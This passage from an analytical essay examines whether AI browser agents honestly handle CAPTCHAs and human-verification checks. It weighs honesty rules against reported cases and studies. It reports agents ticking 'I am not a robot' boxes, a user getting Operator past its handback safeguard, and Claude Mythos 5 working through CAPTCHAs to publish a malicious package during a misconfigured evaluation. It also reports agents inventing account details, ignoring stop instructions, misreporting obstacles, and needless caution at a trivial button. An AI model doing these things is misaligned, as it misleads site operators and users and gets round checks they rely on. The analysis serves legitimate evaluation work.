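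| Proceeding | A person completed the check (false) | No check came up, unless the agent reports it | In doubt: depends on the reading | Broken | Broken if the agent stays silent; met if it reports the tick | In doubt |
| Proceeding with a signature | An agent completed it, if the operator sees the signature; otherwise a person did | No check came up, unless the agent reports it | In doubt: depends on the reading | In doubt | Broken if the agent stays silent; met if it reports the tick | In doubt |

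Whether the click is read as a claim or as operating a control affects only the "no false statement" column, and only for the three responses in which software ticks the box. All three break that duty if the click is a claim and meet it otherwise. The results for handing back control and refusing don't change.

The verdicts on false impressions don't change, because an agent can create a false impression without stating anything. The owner set up a check for people, sees that a visitor passed it, and concludes that a person is there. The click causes that false belief whether or not it also counts as a statement. An owner who sees the check as just a filter against abuse is an exception, because they will conclude only that the visitor isn't abusive, which is true of the camper's agent. But the agent can't know how the owner sees the check, and the label on the box suggests that the owner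 will conclude a person is there.

What the user believes and whether the site permits software don't depend on what a click means either. So a developer who proves that ticking the box isn't a statement has answered only one of the four objections.

Whether the signed agent can honestly proceed depends on whether the campsite's owner sees its signature. It isn't enough for only Cloudflare, which supplies the CAPTCHA, to see it, because OpenAI's 2025 rule against misleading third parties would apply equally to the owner.

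Refusing is the safest response towards the site, but the agent can still mislead the user about why it refused. An agent that could have ticked the box shouldn't say it "couldn't" get past the check. It should say that it isn't allowed to complete CAPTCHAs, so the user knows that trying again won't help. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

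In a passage about keeping instructions confidential, OpenAI ranked refusing to answer above a lie of omission, and a lie of omission above an outright lie. Applied to the campsite case, that ranking would put refusing ahead of falsely ticking the box. But according to the outside reader's notes, Anthropic regards the risk of Claude being overly cautious as just as real as the risk of it being harmful or dishonest. That is a reason to hand back control rather than end the task when the user is there and could tick the box.

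CAPTCHAs that run in the background have no box to tick, so the agent makes no statement about being human, but they can still produce a false impression. When reCAPTCHA v3 gives an agent's session a score of 0.7, the site's operator will take the visitor for a person. An agent that browsed normally did not create this impression on purpose, which matters because OpenAI's texts on deception are mostly about intent. If the developer has given the agent a "stealth" mode that imitates human browsing, the false impression is intended from the start.

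### What the user's "yes" changes

OpenAI put its 2025 rule against lying at what it calls the user level. Rules at that level are defaults that a user or developer can switch off only with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz confirms that user-level principles still work this way in the 2026 version.

This counts against proceeding without asking. "Book me a pitch for Saturday" is not an explicit instruction to pass as human, and the agent can't assume permission on the grounds that any camper would obviously say yes. In a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might decide "as a decision the user has already made". The passage is about second thoughts, such as regretting an angry email, but an agent that presumes consent at a checkbox also treats a prediction as a decision.

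The case is different if the agent explains that the site requires proof of a human visitor and asks whether to tick the box anyway, because the user's "yes" looks very much like an explicit instruction. The 2025 Spec has a parallel example in which a developer tells a chatbot named Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI marks Fred's evasive answer as compliant but adds that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its usage policies, so the responsibility moves from the model to the person who gave the instruction.

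At the campsite, that person is the user. The January 2025 rule forbade users from intentionally misrepresenting the extent to which others were dealing with an agent. A user who didn't know about the tick hasn't intentionally misrepresented anything, but one who read the question and pressed "yes" may have. So asking first, which seems more careful, can put the user at greater risk of breaking the rule. I doubt many people who press "yes" think they are taking responsibility for a false answer to a website.

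OpenAI's rules were consistent when it launched Operator, because the user took over at a CAPTCHA and no one had to misrepresent anything. Its current guidance for developers lets an agent solve a CAPTCHA once the user confirms. This is compatible with the wording of the 2025 honesty rule for models, since the user has agreed, but is hard to reconcile with the rule for users unless the click only operates a control. It is also doubtful that a single "yes" to both the payment and the box counts as an explicit instruction to mislead.

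The user can also waive some of what the agent owes them. In October 2026 OpenAI moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the top level of authority, which nobody can override, to the user level. Mowshowitz regretted the change but passes on an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes little practical difference. A user could presumably tell the agent to stop reporting verification boxes, but that would release the agent only from its duty to the user, because the campsite's owner hasn't agreed to anything.

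Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version also adds a note that the model should not circumvent restrictions "through delegation or indirect action". If a developer has forbidden the agent to solve CAPTCHAs, sending the puzzle to a solving service would be an obvious breach. The agent could still hand it to the user, because the restriction is on software completing the check.

### When the machine resumes

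Handing back control may also seem to mislead the site. The owner sees a passed check followed by more clicks and assumes that the same person made them, but the user only ticked the box and the agent made the later clicks. People often mislead with true statements, and this could be an example. The tick was honest, but the agent benefits from a false belief that the tick helped to create.

The usual answer is that a passed check shows only that a person was there when the box was ticked. Someone can pass a CAPTCHA and then let the browser fill in the address form, or hand the laptop to a colleague. A site owner who concludes that a person made every later click is assuming more than the check shows, and the agent hasn't encouraged that mistake as long as it doesn't disguise its traffic. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, the agent's silence wouldn't be a lie of omission either, because that part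 of the rule concerned what the user understands.

I think this answer is right for the campsite, but it can't be right in general. A company could pay staff to tick boxes all day on behalf of ten thousand agents. Every tick would be true, but the operation would exist to make site operators believe something false. The camper's case is different because the customer ticks the box, and the agent then does what the customer was about to do anyway, which is pay for one pitch.

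Many cases fall in between, such as an employee who ticks a box for an unknown customer, or a user who ticks once before the agent reads a whole site. The more the agent does that the person who ticked the box would never have done, the weaker the excuse that a human really did tick it. A developer can reduce the problem by limiting how much an agent does after each handback, or by having it sign its requests.

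## Reported cases set against stated policy

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each publicly addressed what their agents should do at a challenge. Four publicised cases between January 2025 and September 2026 give some indication of whether the agents comply. In two, an OpenAI product completed a challenge itself, although OpenAI had originally promised to leave CAPTCHAs to the user. The other two were reported as stories about Google's and Anthropic's models, but neither tested the policy readers probably had in mind.

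### Operator, January 2025

When OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025, it promised that the agent would ask the user to take over at a CAPTCHA.

Robert MacCloy, who tried Operator on launch day for Scrunch's *ChatGPT launches Operator web browser agent* (2025), found that it did not solve CAPTCHAs and that the user had to step in. Operator's traffic came from cloud machines, so Cloudflare, Akamai and similar services flagged some of it as automated and usually showed a CAPTCHA. MacCloy called this a conservative choice that would please website administrators but add a lot of friction. If anything, the agent was too cautious. While looking for a car product, it asked permission before pressing a large red "Continue" button that only moved the search to its next step.

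Another early user posted a Reddit video showing a different outcome. According to BGR's *Watch ChatGPT's Operator AI Agent Solve A CAPTCHA Like A Human* (2025), Operator reported that a CAPTCHA was in the way and asked the user to solve it. The user, who had set up the session to steer the agent past this point, declined, and Operator then solved that image puzzle and the ones that followed.

BGR quoted no reply from OpenAI and expected the company to block such tricks. It remains unknown whether OpenAI blocked them, how many attempts the user needed, and whether the trick would have worked for anyone else.

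The two accounts are compatible, since Operator handed CAPTCHAs back by default and a determined user got it to stop. BGR described the safeguard as an "inability" to get past CAPTCHAs without a human, but the video suggests that Operator could solve them and that OpenAI had only trained it not to.

This clearly broke the promise on OpenAI's product page that the user would take over. It is much less clear that it broke the research page's looser wording about confirmation, because the agent had asked and the user had made it fairly obvious that they wanted it to continue. The user was also working against Operator's safeguards, which OpenAI's launch rules forbade. The video is therefore good evidence that the training could fail under pressure, but it tells us little about what would happen to someone who only wanted to book a campsite.

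### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

When OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it did not say whether users would still take over at CAPTCHAs, so its position was less clear by the time of the best-known case.

Later that month, a Reddit user posted screenshots of the new agent converting a video on a website that used a Cloudflare check. The agent ticked the verification box, passed, and continued the conversion. In its running narration, it said ticking the box was necessary to prove that it was not a bot. The agent passed the screening of its browser and session, but no image puzzle appeared, so the case doesn't show whether it could solve one.

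Benj Edwards reported the screenshots in Ars Technica on 28 July, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent casually clicks through "I am not a robot" verification test*. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists 26 articles from the five days to 1 August. The entry's AI-generated overview, which does not represent the OECD's official views, traces the claim to the Reddit screenshots and says nobody had independently verified it. The 26 articles therefore amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

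The claim also became exaggerated as people repeated it. According to the monitor's summary of a Daily Mail article, the agent defeated two-step verification as well as a CAPTCHA. That may be a garbled account of an agent that ticked a box and then started a conversion. A Spanish headline announced that ChatGPT could solve these CAPTCHAs better than the reader, but ticking one box doesn't support either claim.

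According to the OECD summary, one article on the list was sceptical: the technology commentator Shelly Palmer wrote that there was no verified evidence of the behaviour and that attempts to reproduce it had failed. The screenshots could still be genuine, because Turnstile may show a box in one session and nothing in the next, and the same agent may treat the same page differently on a second visit. But the reported failures are a reason not to assume that the agent always did this.

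The summaries include OpenAI's general assurances about safeguards and user permissions, but no explanation of this click and no comment from Cloudflare. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether the agent was supposed to stop at the box, so several explanations remain possible.

#### Why the agent ticked the box

OpenAI's rule may have covered puzzles but not checkboxes. This is plausible because Cloudflare itself promotes Turnstile as a replacement for CAPTCHAs, so a developer who used the same terms could train an agent to hand back every CAPTCHA and still let it tick a Turnstile box. The agent's narration fits this explanation, since the agent recognised the box as a check on bots and showed no hesitation about ticking it. However, OpenAI had published nothing that distinguished puzzles from checkboxes, and a user who read the January promise would not have guessed that the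 rule made this distinction.

The agent may instead have broken a rule that did cover the box. OpenAI's tests of Operator had shown that it sometimes failed to ask before risky actions, so an occasional lapse at a checkbox would not be very surprising. Palmer's account of failed attempts fits this explanation slightly better than a gap in the rule, which should produce the same click nearly every time. The support is weak, though, because it is unclear whether the agent handed back control in those attempts or no box appeared.

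It is also possible that OpenAI dropped the rule when it merged Operator into ChatGPT. Its silence on the subject fits that explanation, but could also mean that nobody thought about it.

The click may have worked because the agent was using a browser that passed Turnstile's tests. Another suggestion is that Cloudflare recognised the agent by its signature and let it in. But Cloudflare had little reason to show a box to a visitor it had already decided to admit, and the signature did not get the same agent past Turnstile in early 2026. Even if Cloudflare did recognise the signature, that would not explain why the agent clicked the box.

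OpenAI could settle much of this in an afternoon by running the same conversion fifty times with a checkbox and fifty times with an image puzzle. If the agent ticks every box and hands back every puzzle, its rule fails to cover checkboxes. If it ticks some boxes and hands back others, it has a rule but follows it unreliably. If it completes both every time, it probably has no rule.

#### What the narration adds

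The agent met the duty to report its actions truthfully, because anyone watching the session could read what it was about to do. It did not ask the user first, however.

The same narration makes the agent's behaviour towards the site harder to excuse. The agent had just described the tick as proof that it isn't a bot, so it is hard to argue that the tick only operated a control. The operator of a free video converter has reason to want a true answer, because each conversion uses computing power and a script could request thousands. The Reddit user wanted only one conversion, so the harm in this case was probably close to nil.

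### Gemini 2.5 on Browserbase, October 2025

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model on 7 October 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, listed "bypassing CAPTCHAs" among the potentially harmful actions that developers could use Google's safety controls to prevent. Offering developers these controls is a weaker commitment than promising that the model will stop at a CAPTCHA.

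The blogger Simon Willison tried the public demonstration the same day, using a sample task that asked the agent to find the most controversial post on the discussion site Hacker News and summarise the debate. The agent went to Google to search for the site and was shown a CAPTCHA, presumably because Google had seen a lot of suspicious traffic from the demonstration's network addresses. After a few rounds of picture puzzles, the search page opened and the agent carried on, but it did the task rather badly, reading only one discussion thread.

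In *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use can solve Google’s own CAPTCHAs*, Willison (2025) credited the model with solving a CAPTCHA. He found nothing in Google's model card against doing so and concluded that the model was working as intended.

The demonstration ran on Browserbase, a browser host with built-in CAPTCHA solving. A longer video showed that Browserbase had solved the CAPTCHA while Gemini was still reasoning about how to. Willison (2025) published a retraction, also dated 7 October, saying he deeply regretted the error, and deleted several social media posts about it. The retraction quotes neither Google nor Browserbase.

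A visitor could easily mistake whatever happened in the Browserbase demonstration for Google's doing, because Google recommends it as one of the two easiest ways to test the feature. In hindsight, Willison's screenshot contained a clue. The model's log shows it trying to press "Skip" and then noting that it had clicked in the wrong place, while several pictures in the browser next to it were already ticked.

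The policy at issue was therefore Browserbase's. Google had built the model and also ran the site whose CAPTCHA was meant to keep software out, but Browserbase's software completed the CAPTCHA. Willison might have seen the same thing on his screen even if Google had trained Gemini to refuse every CAPTCHA.

The retraction doesn't clear Gemini, however. The log includes Gemini's statement that it needed to click the squares containing motorcycles to proceed, but no sign that it considered handing the puzzle to the user. Roundtable's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that a closely related model could often have solved such a puzzle. Willison called the solve "unprompted", so he presumably saw no request for confirmation either. It is unknown whether Gemini would have completed the puzzle without Browserbase's help, or whether Google's safety system would have intervened first.

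Anyone repeating such a test should first turn off the host's CAPTCHA solver. If they can't, they can compare the actions the model proposed with the changes on the page. If a puzzle disappears without the model clicking on it, other software was responsible.

### Claude Mythos 5, September 2026

A Claude model's trouble with a CAPTCHA made the news in September 2026. The model was not running in Claude in Chrome, where Anthropic prohibits "bypassing captchas", or in any other consumer product.

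According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic had told the model that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error.

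The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and wait for its fictional target to install it. It needed a PyPI account to publish the package and an email address to open the account. It encountered CAPTCHAs while signing up.

Anthropic released the transcript with its fuller assessment in September. The data scientist Colin Fraser went through the document of more than 1,000 pages and posted his findings on Bluesky. Dellinger (2026) reported on the posts in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* on 11 September. The model deliberated at length over mismatched shapes, failed to notice that one CAPTCHA had opened in a new window, and raised the possibility that the test was "broken by design". It also spent about half an hour on unnecessary CAPTCHAs after it had already created the email address.

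Fraser's estimate that CAPTCHAs took up "like 95%" of the transcript was an impression and is probably too high. By Anthropic's timeline, the model published its first package at around action 1,400 of 1,881, so roughly a quarter of its actions came afterwards, including the theft of login credentials. Fraser was talking about the amount of text, though, which could be spread unevenly across the actions.

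The headline was misleading in a more important way, because the CAPTCHAs slowed the model down but did not keep it out. It eventually found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked, registered an account and published its package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

#### Whether a consumer policy applied

Anthropic ran the exercise without the classifiers and monitoring that it adds to released models, and the rule for Claude in Chrome applies to a different product. The model did have its ordinary safety training, but when it was given an attack to carry out and told that nothing was real, that training alone did not stop it from working through one CAPTCHA after another.

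In the transcript, the model encountered bot protection on PyPI's registration page and remarked that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. The site was the real PyPI, as the bot protection had suggested.

Anthropic later replayed the transcript up to that moment and asked the model about its plans. In one reply, the model promised to stop if it met identity verification that looked genuine. A CAPTCHA checks that a visitor is human but doesn't verify identity, so the model did not strictly break that promise in the original run. But a model that treats a CAPTCHA as just another obstacle is unlikely to distinguish carefully between the two kinds of check.

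In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and accepted that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. But in September it concluded that the model had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, and it regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says its production safeguards would give further protection. The safeguards it describes are aimed at hacking and other dangerous actions, so they may not stop an agent from ticking a CAPTCHA box to order groceries.

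In one of Anthropic's follow-up experiments, researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. The experiment concerned hacking targets, and other models may follow earlier instructions more reliably. But the result matters to developers whose CAPTCHA policy is a sentence in the agent's instructions, because that sentence usually comes at the start of a long task and the CAPTCHA may not appear until the end.

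Nobody has shown what Claude in Chrome would have done with the same puzzle. Schneier's post links to an Anthropic file as the source of the story, but the file's name is dated 10 September and Fraser was already quoting the transcript on 9 September, so the link probably points to the wrong document.

### What a single case can establish

A single recording of Claude in Chrome completing a CAPTCHA, with no other software involved, would be enough to show that Anthropic's prohibition had failed at least once. None of these four cases provides that evidence. The Reddit video does show Operator completing a CAPTCHA, although its users had reason to think that it would always hand CAPTCHAs back.

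A single reported case can't show how often an agent departs from its policy. Suppose a popular agent meets 100,000 challenges a day. If its safeguard works well and it hands back 99.9% of them, it still completes 100 a day, any of which could end up on Reddit. If the safeguard barely works and it hands back only half, it completes 50,000, but a screenshot of one would look the same.

People are also more likely to post about an agent ticking "I'm not a robot", which is funny, than about one asking its user to tick the box. MacCloy reported an ordinary handback because he was writing on launch day, when even Operator's routine behavior was news. A year later, he probably wouldn't have mentioned it. Collecting more screenshots would not correct this bias, because people would still leave out the uneventful sessions.

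Anthropic's review is unusual because it includes the total number of runs searched. The company went through 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't show how Claude handles CAPTCHAs, because Anthropic was searching for unauthorised access and did not report how many runs involved a human check or what Claude did at each one. In August, Anthropic found a seventh run in a set of transcripts that its first scan had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Since Anthropic missed a case despite having all the logs, outsiders working from a few screenshots are very likely missing many.

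An agent's own account of its actions also needs to be read with care. ChatGPT agent's remark about proving that it wasn't a bot was false as a claim about itself, but it is much harder to know whether the remark had anything to do with why the agent clicked. That is a reason not to treat it as a confession. Anthropic had the whole transcript of its own incident and still came to regret taking Claude's explanations at face value.

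Some reports have no bearing on policy. Schneier mentioned the story of the struggling Claude model alongside unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of absurd CAPTCHAs, and commented that it was "hard to know what to believe". Both stories could easily be true, since they concern different models and different puzzles. The game is not meant to keep software out, so an agent that completes it has not overridden anyone's wishes, and its success does not show whether it would stop at the campsite's payment page.

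To measure how often an agent follows its policy, a tester has to record what it does at every challenge, including the routine ones. The tester also needs to know the agent's version and whether the browser host is solving challenges for it.

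## Controlled tests of what shipped agents do

Unlike a screenshot, a controlled test can measure an agent's consistency, the share of CAPTCHA encounters in which it follows its stated policy. If a developer promises that the user will take over at CAPTCHAs, and the agent hands back control at 45 of the 50 it meets, its consistency is 90%.

Researchers usually publish something else, namely how often an agent got past a site's defences. Suppose an agent whose developer promises handing back makes 100 visits:

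- On 50 visits, a background check admits it without showing anything.
- On 24, it meets a CAPTCHA and hands it to the user.
- On 18, it tries to solve the CAPTCHA and fails.
- On 8, it solves the CAPTCHA.

The agent had a decision to make on only 50 visits and followed the policy on 24 of them, a consistency of 48%. A study of bot defences would report that it got in by itself 58% of the time. Counting every failure to get in as good behaviour would give 42 correct responses out of 50, or 84%, while counting every silent admission as a breach would give 24%.

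The 18 failed attempts count as breaches because the agent was trying to do what its developer had said it would leave to the user. The Claude model that Schneier described also tried and failed rather than refusing.

The studies discussed here were designed to measure how well defences keep bots out or how well agents finish tasks. None was designed to measure consistency, so the evidence on policy has to come from their prompts, scoring rules and appendices.

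### The same models in different products

In January and February 2026, Fayolle and colleagues collected the technical traces of six agents and also recorded which agents got past a page's defences. They built ten versions of a simple page with a clock and a form for posting a message. One version had no defence, seven had one defence each, and two combined several. To succeed, an agent had to submit the form with an identifier that the page generated for that visit.

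Most of the ten sites can't test an agent's policy on CAPTCHAs. One relied on robots.txt, another on reCAPTCHA v3, and another on Anubis, which makes the visitor's browser do a calculation before it can enter. At these three, the agent doesn't have to decide whether to solve a CAPTCHA. The clearest test came from the two sites guarded by Prosopo, an open-source CAPTCHA with a verification button. Turnstile guarded two more, but it doesn't always show a checkbox.

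OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, completed the Prosopo CAPTCHA with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It refused once in 114 total visits. Claude in Chrome, which the researchers call Claude for Chrome, ran the same two models and refused 20 times in 124 total visits.

Browser Use also ran Sonnet 4.5 and failed at Prosopo, but the researchers don't describe it as refusing. They saw Browser Use find the right element on the page and then fail to click it. The same model could therefore complete a CAPTCHA in one product and fail it in another.

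The gap between 20 refusals and one is good evidence that Anthropic's extension adds something the models lack elsewhere. Some agents, particularly those running Claude models, cited internal guidelines against bypassing human-verification challenges when they refused. An agent's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the OpenClaw comparison and the rule on Anthropic's help page.

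### Twenty refusals and a perfect score

Fayolle and colleagues nevertheless score Claude in Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 as passing all ten sites, including the two that used Prosopo. They don't say which model produced the 20 refusals.

Their scoring rule explains part of this. The researchers gave each combination of product, model and site a single mark, no matter how many times the agent visited. If an agent failed with the normal prompt, they tried a special prompt, and the mark could come from either. A pass therefore means the agent got in with at least one of the prompts, but it may have refused on other visits.

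The normal prompt told the agent to respond to a CAPTCHA as an ordinary person would, by following the instructions on the screen. The special prompt also allowed bypass techniques. Both prompts called for something Anthropic's rule appears to forbid, so a refusal under either is stronger evidence than a refusal when the user never mentions CAPTCHAs.

Claude in Chrome made 102 visits with the normal prompt and 22 with the special one. If the 102 visits were spread evenly over two models and ten sites, each model visited each site about five times, and the two Prosopo sites received about 20 visits in total.

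Both models may have refused on all 20 of those visits, and the researchers may then have switched to the special prompt. Sonnet would then have complied, and Opus would have tried and failed. This fits the number of refusals, the 22 extra visits, and the researchers' remark that Opus found the right part of the CAPTCHA but didn't manage the click. If so, Claude in Chrome kept to its rule until the user used the special prompt.

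Alternatively, the rule may have held only for Opus. Opus would then account for all the refusals, about ten under each prompt, while Sonnet completed the CAPTCHA from the start. This fits better with the researchers' statement that special prompts didn't improve the overall success rate, but it leaves almost no visits in which Opus could have tried to click and failed.

The refusal rate at Prosopo would be about 20 out of 42 if the special prompt broke down Sonnet's refusals, and about 20 out of 30 if only Opus refused. These figures are rough because the visits may not have been spread evenly and both explanations may be partly true. The 20 refusals are not a perfect record, but the pass mark doesn't prove that Claude in Chrome ignores its rule. The researchers have released an anonymised dataset of the visits, which may be enough to settle the question.

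Anthropic's help page is undated, so its current wording may be newer than the tests. But the agents referred to a guideline, which suggests that a similar rule was already in place.

### How much a run of refusals can prove

Even a perfect record of 20 refusals in 20 tries would leave a good deal of doubt. If an agent fails to refuse with probability *p* at each CAPTCHA, and the tries are independent, the chance of 20 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The largest failure rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

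(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The agent could therefore be attempting up to about 14% of the CAPTCHAs it meets. A tester would need 299 refusals in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1%, and nearly 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

The calculation also makes the test look stronger than it is, because 20 visits to the same CAPTCHA with much the same instructions aren't really independent. If something about Prosopo's wording prompted the refusals, another 20 visits would repeat the result without showing what the agent does at a reCAPTCHA checkbox.

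By the same arithmetic, an agent that got into a site on all five visits could still have a true success rate as low as 55%.

### ChatGPT agent at Prosopo and Turnstile

ChatGPT agent completed the Prosopo CAPTCHA without repeated prompting by using the verification button directly. It made 50 visits with the normal prompt, probably about five to each site.

This is the best controlled evidence that ChatGPT agent doesn't always hand CAPTCHAs back to the user. OpenAI had promised in January 2025 that Operator, the agent's predecessor, would do so. The evidence is better than the Reddit screenshots from July 2025 because the researchers owned the site and checked that the form arrived. However, the prompt had told the agent to follow the on-screen instructions, which is close to giving permission in advance. OpenAI's guidance for developers doesn't accept advance permission for CAPTCHAs.

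The test also made it almost impossible for agents to hand back control. The prompt told them to stop and report that they were blocked if they hadn't got in within 15 seconds or after one retry. If an agent had paused for a person, nobody would have been ready to take over, and the agent would probably have been recorded as blocked. The results show that ChatGPT agent sometimes proceeds when told to, but not how often it would hand back control to a user who was there.

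ChatGPT agent's stall at Turnstile should be grouped with the background checks because the agent had nothing to accept or refuse. After stalling, it sometimes gave up, but at other times it went to the other test sites and clicked buttons there, apparently trying to gain access through a less protected page. This didn't work, and it went against the user's instruction to stop.

Skyvern behaved worse with Prosopo's CAPTCHA. In some visits it repeatedly reloaded the page, and in others it tried to open an account on Prosopo's own website using made-up details. The official result was a timeout. A rule about whether an agent may solve CAPTCHAs doesn't cover this behavior, which could bother a site operator more than an agent ticking the CAPTCHA box would.

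### Login pages behind four services

Ousat and colleagues gave eight agents the narrower task of filling in a username and password on a test login page and submitting it. The pages used hCaptcha, reCAPTCHA v2, reCAPTCHA v3 or Turnstile, in seven variants altogether. The paper, which appeared in July 2026 and was revised in November, contains two forms of the prompt. The shorter one doesn't mention challenges, while the longer one tells the agent to attempt any challenge before submitting the form.

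In their comparison of agents as shipped, the researchers gave each agent five tries at each variant and gave the promising ones ten more. An agent passed if it succeeded at least once in each round, so two successes in 15 tries could be enough. That is a sensible standard for measuring a threat, since an attacker can keep trying, but a poor measure of how often an agent succeeds.

Perplexity's Comet passed none of the variants. It declined to fill in or submit the login forms and cited concerns about bypassing authentication, so the researchers attribute its failure to a deliberate safety policy. But Comet might well have declined the same forms without a CAPTCHA, since a stranger's instruction to enter a password on an unfamiliar site looks a little like an attempt to break into an account. To learn what Comet does at a CAPTCHA, a tester would have to put one in front of something innocuous,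 such as a survey. Even then, the tester could not calculate how consistently Comet follows Perplexity's rule, since Perplexity appears to have published none.

Manus, a commercial agent that runs on its maker's servers, also failed at every variant, but probably for a different reason. Ousat and colleagues report that agents often recognised the visible CAPTCHAs and clicked on them repeatedly but couldn't solve them. Manus probably couldn't either, though they don't describe its attempts separately.

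Skyvern's hosted service, which the company advertises as able to solve CAPTCHAs, passed both variants of reCAPTCHA v2 and the invisible form of Turnstile. It also got past hCaptcha's easier setting at least once, but never submitted the form afterwards. When the researchers ran Skyvern's open-source version on their own machines, without the company's dedicated CAPTCHA-solving component, it passed no CAPTCHAs. The two versions may also have used different models, but the missing component is the most obvious explanation, and it fits the Browserbase demonstration, where the host did the solving.

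Browser Use also promises that its hosted service solves CAPTCHAs, but its results support the promise less well. The hosted service passed both forms of Turnstile and failed every variant of hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA. The self-hosted version had the same results, so the advertised feature made no visible difference.

### When the browser decides the result

A further experiment by Ousat and colleagues shows why silent admission needs its own column. They ran four open-source agents in four browser environments, with 20 trials of each combination and no changes to the agents themselves. In three of the environments, reCAPTCHA v3 rejected every agent every time. In the fourth, it admitted each agent in at least 18 of the 20 trials, and the remaining runs failed because the agent didn't finish the login.

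The change from 0% to 90% or more came from the browser; the agents had not become more or less willing to pass a human check.

This probably also explains the sharpest disagreement between the two studies. Fayolle and colleagues found that reCAPTCHA v3 admitted Browser Use in its ordinary mode, and even simple automation scripts. Ousat and colleagues found that it rejected Browser Use, both hosted and self-hosted. The local tools in Fayolle's study connected from university addresses, which may have looked trustworthy. Ousat and colleagues also warn that reCAPTCHA v3 scores can change over time and vary between sites. The disagreement is about when Google's check admits a visitor, so it doesn't show whether Browser Use follows a policy.

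### When nobody mentions the CAPTCHA

An ordinary user who asks an agent to book a campsite doesn't mention CAPTCHAs. The test closest to that situation is Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, which is undated but can't be older than July 2025 because it includes ChatGPT agent. Scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents carried out five tasks, including signing up for an account, answering a survey and writing a review. The test ran 150 sessions against each of five detection systems.

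Roundtable sells Proof of Human, which ranked first of the five systems by identifying over 86% of the bots. The company didn't measure how often the systems mistook people for bots, and it hadn't released its data, so its ranking deserves some suspicion.

In a note about hCaptcha, Roundtable writes that many AI agents refuse to attempt CAPTCHAs, that its prompts didn't explicitly encourage them to, and that most agents "could easily solve the challenges when they attempted to". If that's right, the agents that stopped were mostly refusing rather than failing. But Roundtable gives no count and doesn't name the agents. It also has an interest in making this point, because hCaptcha is a competitor and counting refusals as detections would inflate its score.

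Ousat and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that agents failed at visible CAPTCHAs because they lacked the ability to solve them. Three differences could explain this:

- **Prompt.** An instruction to attempt the challenge should reduce refusals and expose inability. With no instruction, an agent that could solve the CAPTCHA may still decline.
- **Version.** Ousat and colleagues ran their self-hosted agents on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Roundtable doesn't list its models, but ChatGPT agent is a newer system.
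- **Task.** A login page can provoke a refusal that has nothing to do with CAPTCHAs, as it did with Comet, while a survey or product review is less likely to.

Of these factors, the prompt is the most plausible explanation for refusals and the version is the most plausible explanation for inability, but no study varied one factor while holding the others fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 60% success rate in Roundtable's other benchmark doesn't contradict the refusals by Claude in Chrome, because that benchmark tested the model and not Anthropic's product.

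A prompt that doesn't mention CAPTCHAs is better for measuring an agent's consistency. Telling the agent to solve whatever it meets tests whether it still follows a rule under pressure from the user. That is also worth knowing, but a developer could fairly object to averaging the two results.

### Going around the CAPTCHA, and what users hear about it

Agents sometimes neither solve a CAPTCHA nor stop at it. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) had agents carry out user-submitted tasks on the live web, compared the agents in pairs, and collected human comments on individual steps. Agents consistently had trouble with three things: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and going directly to web addresses.

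In a follow-up on CAPTCHAs, OpenAI's o4-mini tried a wider variety of ways around them than the other models did. A model's habits evidently affect what happens at a CAPTCHA even when the product's developer has set no rule. The variety doesn't show whether the workarounds were acceptable. An agent respects the CAPTCHA on a campsite's page if it finds the opening hours on a tourist board's page instead, but not if it looks for a way into the campsite's site that the CAPTCHA doesn't cover.

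Like HLL, BrowserArena counts an unresolved CAPTCHA as a failure, so an agent that handed it back to the user as promised would appear to have failed unless someone read the agent's steps.

The study's main finding on honesty towards users is that DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, consistently misled them about whether it had closed pop-up banners. This is a reason not to rely on an agent's own summary of how it got past an obstacle, though it isn't evidence that DeepSeek-R1 misreports CAPTCHAs. Skyvern similarly made up an answer when Fayolle and colleagues asked it for its browser's version number. They caught it because they had the browser's real details, but a user who reads "no verification was required" usually has nothing to compare it with.

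### Stated policy and observed behaviour, product by product

The last column of the table below rates the evidence on how each product behaves at a visible CAPTCHA. The rating doesn't count cases where a product passed a background check. The tests of Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT agent date from early 2026, and both products may have changed since.

| Product | Stated policy | Observed behaviour | Strength of evidence |
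|---|---|---|---|
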